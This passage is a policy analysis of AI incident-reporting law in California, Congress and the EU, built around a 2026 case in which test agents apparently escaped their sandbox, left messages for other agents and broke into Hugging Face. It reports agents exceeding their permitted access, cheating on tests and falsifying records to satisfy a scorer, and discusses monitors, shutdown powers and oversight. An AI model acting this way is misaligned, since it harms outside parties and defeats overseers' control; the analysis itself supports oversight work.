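Arnold and Llerena propose a lower reporting threshold. Developers would report events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Loss of control and the theft of a model would count even if they harmed nobody. The existing narrow categories would remain, but would apply only to fuller and more burdensome disclosures. An agency could adjust the list, since some events will become less informative once researchers understand them.

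The warnings OpenAI received offer a rough test of this proposal. Suppose the law had required developers to report within 15 days of discovering that an agent had reached the internet without permission. Agents did this by 26 May, and an internal team noticed at around the same time, so a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A report based on the 27 June alert would have been due by 12 July, during the attack, and one based on the 5 July alert by 20 July, after it had ended. Unless the deadline were much shorter, only the earliest warning would have led to a report before the attack.

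It is less clear that the state would have acted on the report. The office would have received a short statement that an agent under test had found a way onto the internet and left messages for other agents. Even OpenAI's security leaders, who knew far more about the system, did not appreciate the significance of those messages in early July. SB 53 lets the office pass reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the law's reporting provisions do not give the office power to halt a test.

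The greater benefit of a legal duty to report might have been inside OpenAI. In June the decision to let the run continue rested on advice from the staff on call. The duty would probably have brought in lawyers and senior managers, who would have had to ask what the agents were doing before describing it to the state. OpenAI has since concluded that it needed clearer rules on when to escalate concerns and who can stop a run. A reporting duty would give a company a reason to write those rules earlier, although it would not supply them.

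A lower threshold would also have covered the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, which SB 53 missed much as the federal crash-reporting order missed Waymo's entries into construction zones. But the state would need more than a short statement. Arnold and Llerena list what they wanted to know in July, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, when OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen anything similar before.

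By the end of August OpenAI had voluntarily answered several of these questions, in far more detail than SB 53 would have required, but it still had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. OpenAI also set the limits of the outside study, and METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise extended or how well the company had investigated. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers because a company that reports voluntarily also chooses what to leave out.

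### The case for a narrow threshold

A low reporting threshold could produce more reports than anyone can use. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If developers had to report every unexpected shortcut, they would be reporting constantly, and a serious warning could be lost among the reports. The FAA had a similar problem when it collected large numbers of drone sightings without first defining a close call.

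The problem is smaller if the reporting threshold depends on a clear boundary. Anthropic found three intrusions in 141,000 test logs, or one in 47,000. Even if other developers' agents intruded ten times as often, the number of reports would be manageable. A rule covering agents that leave their permitted environment or enter someone else's system without permission would catch most of the 2026 incidents but exclude ordinary cheating. It would also avoid arguments about whether an agent meant to deceive anyone.

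The cost of writing a report is a weak objection as long as so little information is required. The regulator estimates that a crash report for a driverless car costs roughly $250, and SB 53's form is probably no harder to complete. Investigating the incident costs much more, particularly during an emergency, when the same engineers are trying to stop the agents. Arnold and Llerena would let a developer send a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the incident. Less urgent events could go into periodic summaries.

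Confidentiality is a more serious concern. The Hugging Face breach involved previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and a detailed report sent before those companies had fixed them would be useful to an attacker. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and directs officials to consider trade secrets and cybersecurity before passing them on. These rules protect developers fairly well, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether a company has reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

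The most persuasive argument for a narrow threshold is that a broad one might discourage developers from looking for problems. SB 53's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents less will have fewer incidents to report. Anthropic searched its old logs voluntarily, and it might have been slower to do so if each discovery had started a 15-day deadline and put a report before the Attorney General, who enforces the law.

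The breach shows how much harm such an incentive could do. OpenAI already had software that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Keeping the threshold high does not remove this incentive, because a developer that doesn't look will miss serious incidents too. Requiring a minimum level of monitoring would be more effective, because a company would then gain nothing by not looking. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that companies have a reason to skip or weaken risk assessments if a reporting duty depends on them and the law sets no minimum standard. They also suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, but an anonymous report would be of little use to a regulator that needed to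 follow up a particular failure.

### Requests to change the law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had declined to support until after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

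This definition would have covered the Hugging Face breach, and the duty to monitor partly addresses the worry about companies not looking. But it is narrower than Arnold and Llerena's proposal. It might not have covered the agent that reached the internet in May, because leaving OpenAI's own sandbox does not alone threaten anyone else's secrets. An agent that defaced an outside website without taking confidential information also seems to fall outside it. The definition would therefore exclude some early warnings that could give a regulator time to act.

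OpenAI made the request in the final days of California's legislative session, and it was unclear whether lawmakers could pass a change in time. They also had a broader description of the law to return to in a California Senate press release on SB 53, which gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents and did not mention death or injury. Under that description, OpenAI would very probably have had to report.

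Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered the law strong. He also told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Those requirements might have been more useful here than another reporting duty.

Other officials used investigations and persuasion. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an inquiry into the breach. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, though it misleadingly says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. In early September, Wiener and lawmakers from New York and Illinois called on the leading developers to agree to an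 industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The pact would be voluntary, so it falls at the mild end of the scale, even though the incident was far more serious than the egg purchase or the Replit deletion.

The European Commission has begun questioning the companies under the AI Act, and Congress is considering federal reporting duties. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal standard instead of the state's if the federal standard is at least equivalent. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. If the office keeps to the view Snow gave in August, the first summary will probably not include the Hugging Face breach.

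## Bills in Congress on incident reporting and graduated shutdown orders

No federal law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, but members of Congress were already drafting reporting requirements. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu of California wrote another House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), whose text is dated 13 July. The intrusion ended that day, and OpenAI disclosed its part in it eight days later, so neither sponsor was responding to the breach.

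The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. Much of the bill therefore probably predates the disclosure too. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill came seven weeks after the discussion draft of that proposal. In the Senate, Mark Warner of Virginia proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which relies on voluntary reports.

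| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Secure AI Development Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that the Commerce Secretary designates | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Anyone who chooses to |
| Reportable events | Attempts to escape control, theft of model weights, dangerous capabilities, near misses | Theft of weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, some deception | Resisting shutdown, concealment, loss of control, or 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Events that materially increase a safety or security risk |
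| Deadline | 7 days | 72 hours | 15 days | None |
| Recipient | Commerce Secretary, who informs congressional leaders | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in | Secretary of Homeland Security | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records laws, with limits on use against the developer | Only officials who need a report may see it; yearly anonymised summary | Exempt from public records laws | Exempt from public records laws; anonymised public database |
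| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | None for failing to report |

### Reporting behaviour, capabilities and near misses

The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to file reports even when no one had been hurt. They would have to report a model that appeared to be evading oversight, deceiving its operators, getting around safeguards or seeking unauthorised access to other systems. They would also have to report certain capabilities, such as the ability to materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or make a biological weapon, so a test result could trigger a report even if no agent had misbehaved.

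The capability criteria may become less useful as models improve. If every new frontier model can help with serious cyberattacks, a report will show little except that a developer has trained a new model. The Commerce Secretary would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the reporting duty covers, and nobody would have to report until then.

The bill also has its own definition of a near miss. A developer must report a listed incident that was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, if only luck or someone else's action prevented it. For example, a developer would probably have to report that its agent obtained a working password for a power company's control system, if the company happened to change the password before the agent could use it. The near-miss clause would not apply if the developer's own network filter had blocked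 the agent.

This distinction makes some sense, because a blocked attempt is evidence that the developer's safeguards work. It is also less restrictive than it looks, because the agent's attempt to gain unauthorised access could itself be reportable even if a safeguard stopped it.

Moran's bill offers developers unusually strong protection in return. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the company that filed it, and governments could not use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for responding to a risk to national security or public safety. A company would still be liable for anything others could prove from independent evidence.

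These limits partly address Adam Thierer's worry that reporting invites litigation, and they give a company less reason to avoid searching its own logs. But a regulator who learns from a report that a developer's sandboxes were weak might be unable to use that information to require better ones. The public safety exception might allow such an order, but the bill doesn't explain how to distinguish preventing a risk from regulating a company.

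### The FRONTIER Act's broader definition

The FRONTIER Act uses the same four categories of critical safety incident as the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but broadens two of them. Under the state laws, a theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The federal bill drops that condition, so a developer would have to report a loss of control that hurt nobody.

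The bill does not define "loss of control." OpenAI's agents left their permitted environment and spent days attacking another company, which fits the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but a developer might argue that it never lost the ability to end the run. A definition that included leaving a sandbox or entering someone else's system would remove the ambiguity, and the Under Secretary might be able to provide one in guidance.

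The 72-hour deadline starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The required report is almost as brief as California's, although the Under Secretary could require more information by regulation.

Other duties increase with the developer's size. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the plan. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether the plan is good enough. That organisation would report at least every six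 months and cover models the developer uses only internally.

After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment, which might add more than the initial report does. A licensed assessor would be entitled to access the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed and would have to state any material limit on that access, whereas OpenAI set the limits of METR and Redwood's study.

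The bill protects incident reports less than Moran's does. It exempts the assessors' reports from federal freedom of information law but has no matching exemption for incident reports, which looks like an oversight. The general exemption for trade secrets would probably cover the most sensitive details. The bill also does not stop officials from using a report against the company that sent it. State attorneys general who opt in would receive the reports and could sue for penalties.

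Trahan's November revision adds near misses, which the July text leaves out, and corrective orders.

### Warner's voluntary database

The Secure AI Development Act would have NIST, the federal standards agency, collect reports of safety incidents from companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society groups. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases the risk" of a system endangering life, health, property or the environment. This definition covers many near misses because it doesn't require harm to occur. NIST would publish examples of what counts as a material increase.

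NIST would identify the causes of each incident and add important incidents to a public database after consulting the developer. This is the only one of the four bills that would regularly give outsiders descriptions of individual incidents. Under it, Hugging Face could have reported the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. But a developer could choose not to report an incident, and outsiders would rarely know enough about a failed test to report it themselves.

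The compulsory part of the bill would require a company to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. A company that still had not complied a week after being notified would be fined at least $100,000 a day. This requirement would have done little about the breach, because most of the agents ran on a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

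### What a shorter deadline would have changed

OpenAI announced its role in the breach the day after confirming it, sooner than any of the bills would have required a report. The deadlines matter more for the earlier warnings. The table shows when a report on each warning would have been due, assuming the warning was reportable and the deadline ran from the day OpenAI noticed it. The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July.

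| Warning | 72 hours (FRONTIER Act) | 7 days (AI Incident Reporting Act) | 15 days (AI Kill Switch Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the internet, about 26 May | 29 May | 2 June | 10 June |
| Alert of 27 June | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
| Alert of 5 July | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |

All three reports would have been due before the attack under a 72-hour deadline, but only the first under a 15-day deadline. The assumption about the clock is generous, however, because the staff on call on 27 June saw no need to stop the run and so may not have believed that anything reportable had happened.

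For fast reporting to help, officials must also read the reports quickly, which the federal road safety regulator often did not do when it required crash reports within a day. A report due on 8 July would have left the Under Secretary's office one day to understand it and call OpenAI.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill deals with stopping a model as well as reporting on it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to be able to do four things:

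- stop the model from running and producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down.

The bill also describes a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a set of measures that a company could apply when there was credible evidence of a coming incident, depending on how severe and immediate the risk was. The mildest measures are slowing the model down, reducing its computing power or limiting users' access. Next, the company could disable one capability, such as running code on outside computers, while leaving the rest of the product available. The harshest measures are suspension and complete shutdown. The company could also move anything that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which would matter if a hospital or power company were using it.

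CISA must consider requiring this framework but need not adopt it. The four compulsory abilities are mostly all-or-nothing, except for suspending particular accounts. If CISA required only those four, it could be like the agency in Ayres and Braithwaite's example, whose only sanction was to take a television station off the air. CISA could still ask a company to disable one function, but the company might never have built a way to do that without shutting off everything else.

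### Emergency orders and appeals

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred. A credible warning would not be enough. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and could go as far as a shutdown.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary would report to Congress. The duty to preserve data is valuable in its own right because a developer could otherwise erase records that investigators need, as Bidder's Edge erased server logs soon after eBay sued it.

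The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. When setting a fine, CISA would consider whether the company had voluntarily disclosed the violation. Minor violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days.

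The bill sets no expiry date for an emergency order and does not require the Secretary to state what would end it. California's freeway restriction on Waymo has a similar defect. The bill also applies only to companies that offer a system through an online service or something similar. It would not reach a company that only published a model for others to download, though such a company could not shut down the copies anyway.

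### Ten deaths or $100 million

The figures of 10 deaths and $100 million are well below the state laws' threshold for catastrophic harm, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. They would still exclude the Hugging Face breach and every other agent incident of 2025 and 2026 described so far. But they apply to only one of the bill's four kinds of covered incident. The other three require no damage at all:

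- sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last of these may be too broad. The bill gives examples, such as a system that alters its safety restrictions or disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, but the definition is not limited to them. Read literally, it might cover Operator's purchase of eggs, since Fowler had asked it only to find the cheapest price. OpenAI would then have to report the purchase to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could issue an emergency order, though a proportionate one would have to be very mild. CISA would need to set a minimum level of seriousness in its rules or guidance.

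### Whether an escaped test is still a test

An incident of any of the four kinds is covered only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. The AI Kill Switch Act defines it as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods. OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's servers, so its agents' actions there were not red-teaming under this definition.

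OpenAI could still rely on the words "other structured testing", which the bill leaves undefined. The word "other" implies that some structured tests fall outside the definition of red-teaming, perhaps because their environment is not controlled. ExploitGym was structured, since it had set tasks and an automatic scorer. On this reading, a developer would get the exemption whether or not its sandbox held.

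A better reading depends on the word "outside". OpenAI's test consisted of assigned targets inside its own systems, so the break-in at Hugging Face happened outside the test, even though the agents were taking part in one. This reading fits the exemption's likely purpose, which is much the same as that of the exclusion in California's law. Researchers have little need for such protection once the behaviour affects another company.

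Either reading is arguable, and the choice between them would determine whether the Secretary could issue an emergency order. A clause ending the exemption when a system reaches anything outside the test environment could prevent a dispute during an attack.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has a narrower exclusion. It applies only if the behaviour arises solely from an evaluation designed to produce it, the model is not in production use during that evaluation, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do after release. OpenAI could probably meet the second condition. For the third, it could cite its finding that agents could be far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's standard software. But it would probably fail the first condition, because Hugging Face was not an assigned target.

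### The definitions applied to the breach

| Provision | Would the Hugging Face breach fit? |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act: evading safeguards or seeking unauthorised access | Very probably, if the Secretary had designated OpenAI and its models |
| AI Incident Reporting Act: dangerous cyber capability | Probably, given what the agents did to two companies' defences |
| AI Incident Reporting Act: near miss | Unclear; Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, but a much more serious harm would have to have been reasonably likely |
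| FRONTIER Act: loss of control | Probably, though the bill does not define the term |
| FRONTIER Act: deception that shows greater catastrophic risk | Disputed, for the same reasons as under state law |
| AI Kill Switch Act: 10 deaths or $100 million | No; nobody died and the known damage was far smaller |
| AI Kill Switch Act: concealment from monitoring | Doubtful; agents falsified some records, but mainly to satisfy a scorer |
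| AI Kill Switch Act: loss-of-control scenario | Yes, if the break-in counts as outside testing |
| Secure AI Development Act: safety or security incident | Very probably, but nobody would have had to report it |

Moran's bill is the clearest fit because its definition is based on what the model tried to do, not on the amount of harm or an undefined idea of control. It was also the first of the three House bills, so Congress had a workable definition to consider before the breach, although the bill could not have become law and taken effect in time.

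### Orders before an incident

The FRONTIER Act also includes emergency orders, but their trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk of a single incident harmful enough to meet the state laws' threshold for catastrophe. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict or suspend a model that presented such a risk, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. The power covers development and internal use, so it could apply to a test like OpenAI's.

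An order could be limited to certain users, purposes or means of access, or to cases where particular safeguards were missing. For example, the Secretary could let a company keep selling a model but forbid the company from running hacking tests without a fully isolated network.

The bill would protect the company more than Lieu's would. The Secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, which would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding of risk to renew it. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to decide on a request to lift it.

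A company could also ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving a provisional order, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. A developer that disagreed with the Secretary might therefore have to keep a product off the market for weeks before reaching a judge. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

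Lieu's bill would allow an order only after an incident, though the incident need not pose a catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would allow one before any incident, but only if there is a catastrophic risk. Neither bill would clearly have let the government intervene after OpenAI's warnings in May and June, when agents had shown a fault but had not yet harmed another company. California was able to act on roughly that kind of fault when it barred Waymo from freeways after near misses. The corrective orders in Trahan's revision might allow intervention at that stage if they do not require proof of an imminent catastrophe.

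### The White House framework

The Trump administration was preparing its own framework for overseeing powerful models before their release. According to Axios' *Scoop*, officials showed companies the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone photograph it. The framework had no process for publicly reporting real-world incidents caused by unreleased models, although the breach was such an incident and had been public for about two weeks.

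The framework might still have left room for companies to tell the government privately. But Axios' sources also said it was unclear how companies should approach the government, who would review the models, and which models the framework covered. The White House replied that it was still working with industry on implementation. A law that imposes a reporting duty would have to settle the same questions.

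### Progress in Congress

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pressed for a committee to amend and vote on it in September. He also wanted to add containment requirements in response to the breach, Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. On 16 September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, according to Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

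Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the four bills compared here appears to have become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Federal override of state law

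The FRONTIER Act would override state rules for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. The other three bills contain no comparable override, though they would exempt the information companies submit from state public records laws.

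Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors' main argument is that companies need one national standard instead of a patchwork of state rules. A national rule would also cover developers that fall outside the three states' laws. But the states' incident reporting rules differ little so far, because all three use the same categories. California's option to accept an equivalent federal standard would also spare companies some duplicate reports without overriding state law.

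The July text is stronger than California's law in some respects: it has a shorter deadline and counts a loss of control even if no one is injured. A state that cares mainly about learning of incidents might accept that exchange, especially since its attorney general could receive the reports and sue.

However, the override is broader than the federal reporting duty. It covers reports of any event that bears on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm, including events that the federal bill does not require anyone to report. California could not adopt the broader reporting duty that OpenAI requested in August, and states could not test whether a lower threshold produced useful warnings or too many reports.

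The length of the override is also in dispute. The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group already objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The override in the July bill has no end date. If Congress set the federal threshold too high, states could not correct it, and companies would have less reason to support an amendment than if the override were about to expire.

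It is also not entirely clear whether the bill covers existing laws. It bars states from enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. California might argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, because the law took effect in January 2026. Developers would answer that the bill must cover laws already in force, because it bars states from enforcing laws and not just from adopting them.

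If the developers are right, the change could leave them for up to six months with no state duty to report and no federal system to report to. The override would take effect immediately, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the federal reporting system. Congress could prevent this gap by delaying the override until the federal system is running.

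## The European Union's first AI Act inquiries into agent incidents

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, EU law already required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on models. The Commission could not yet have punished the company for failing to report it, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, three weeks before it first used them.

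### Two reporting duties

The AI Act has one reporting duty for AI systems and another for the models inside them. The first, Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if certain EU product safety laws cover it, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent is not necessarily high-risk. Article 73 would probably not cover Operator, which bought groceries, or Replit's coding agent.

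Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks these providers must address. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but Article 55 does not specify a number of days.

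A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission endorsed in 2025, explains in detail how providers can comply. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews (2026). A company that does not sign must still meet the legal duties and show in another way that it does.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, in the wording that the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* reproduces. The harms are death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73*, an official copy of the amended text, gives these deadlines for high-risk systems:

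| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states) | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider may send an incomplete report first and the rest later, much as Arnold and Llerena proposed for American law. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. Article 73 also gives the regulator seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures, a deadline that the American crash-reporting order lacks.

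Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet because it requires only providers of high-risk systems to report. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for those systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay did not affect Article 55, which is the relevant duty for the incidents of 2026.

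### What counts as serious

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The AI Act sets a lower threshold, under which serious damage to property is enough. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable in the EU, but warn that future incidents may not be.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. However, the Act requires providers to report an incident only if it has led to one of the listed harms, so they can lawfully keep near misses to themselves.

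OpenAI's conduct after the breach shows how much depends on whether an incident counts as "serious". In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI had not reported the hijacking of a German-language website either.

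Euractiv presented the RubyGems case as a failure to follow EU rules, while acknowledging that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI has a reasonable defence based on the text alone. If its account is right, nobody suffered serious harm, and a failed attempt to exploit a flaw is only a near miss. The website incident is harder to excuse because the owner lost control of the site, although the damage may still have been too small to count as serious. The Commission could settle such questions by publishing examples of agent incidents it expects companies to report.

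### The Commission's powers

The AI Act itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), gives the Commission a series of increasingly severe powers over general-purpose models.

| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Article 91 | Ask for safety documents and anything else it needs to judge compliance |
| Model evaluation | Article 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it |
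| Corrective measures | Article 93 | Require the provider to meet its duties or reduce a systemic risk |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Article 93 | Require the provider to limit the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it |
| Fine | Article 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can also hold a structured dialogue with the company before sending a request. These powers come closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than any others available to regulators for AI agents so far.

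Evaluations could reveal far more than a company's own report. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the detailed rules, which took effect on 10 August. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level that the provider's own staff have. It can also require the provider to turn off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. Before August, the Commission depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web.

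The Commission does not have to take the steps in order. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

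A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can see the Commission's file. The Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years, so a slow inquiry into the 2026 incidents would not run out of time soon.

One weakness of the Act is that its harshest measures apply to products on the market. Withdrawal is a serious threat to a company whose product is dangerous, but it does nothing about a prototype the company never planned to sell. For an incident inside a developer's own laboratory, the practical sanctions are corrective measures and fines, and both are available only if the Act covers the laboratory.

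### From briefings to information requests

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed them before their public announcements, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. OpenAI announced its role two days after finding the first evidence of it, so the Commission must have learned of it within those two days. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally".

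The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity. The requests went to so many companies and covered such varied subjects that they look more like a general compliance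 check than an inquiry into the agent incidents.

The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Digital Omnibus, a company may decline a "simple request" about AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, but any answer it gives must be correct. Righini reads the rules for models more strictly and considers a refusal punishable. A company that relied on the title to justify a refusal would be taking a considerable risk.

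The inquiry became more specific in October, although the clearest details came from the press. On 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Virkkunen spoke publicly about the requests that day and again in Dublin on 14 October (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). She said they covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. She did not name either company in Dublin.

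Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the formal requests to the summer's events. It reported that the AI Office had asked both companies about the incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. That judgment explains why the Commission moved from informal contact to formal requests, but Virkkunen does not mention it in any of her quoted remarks.

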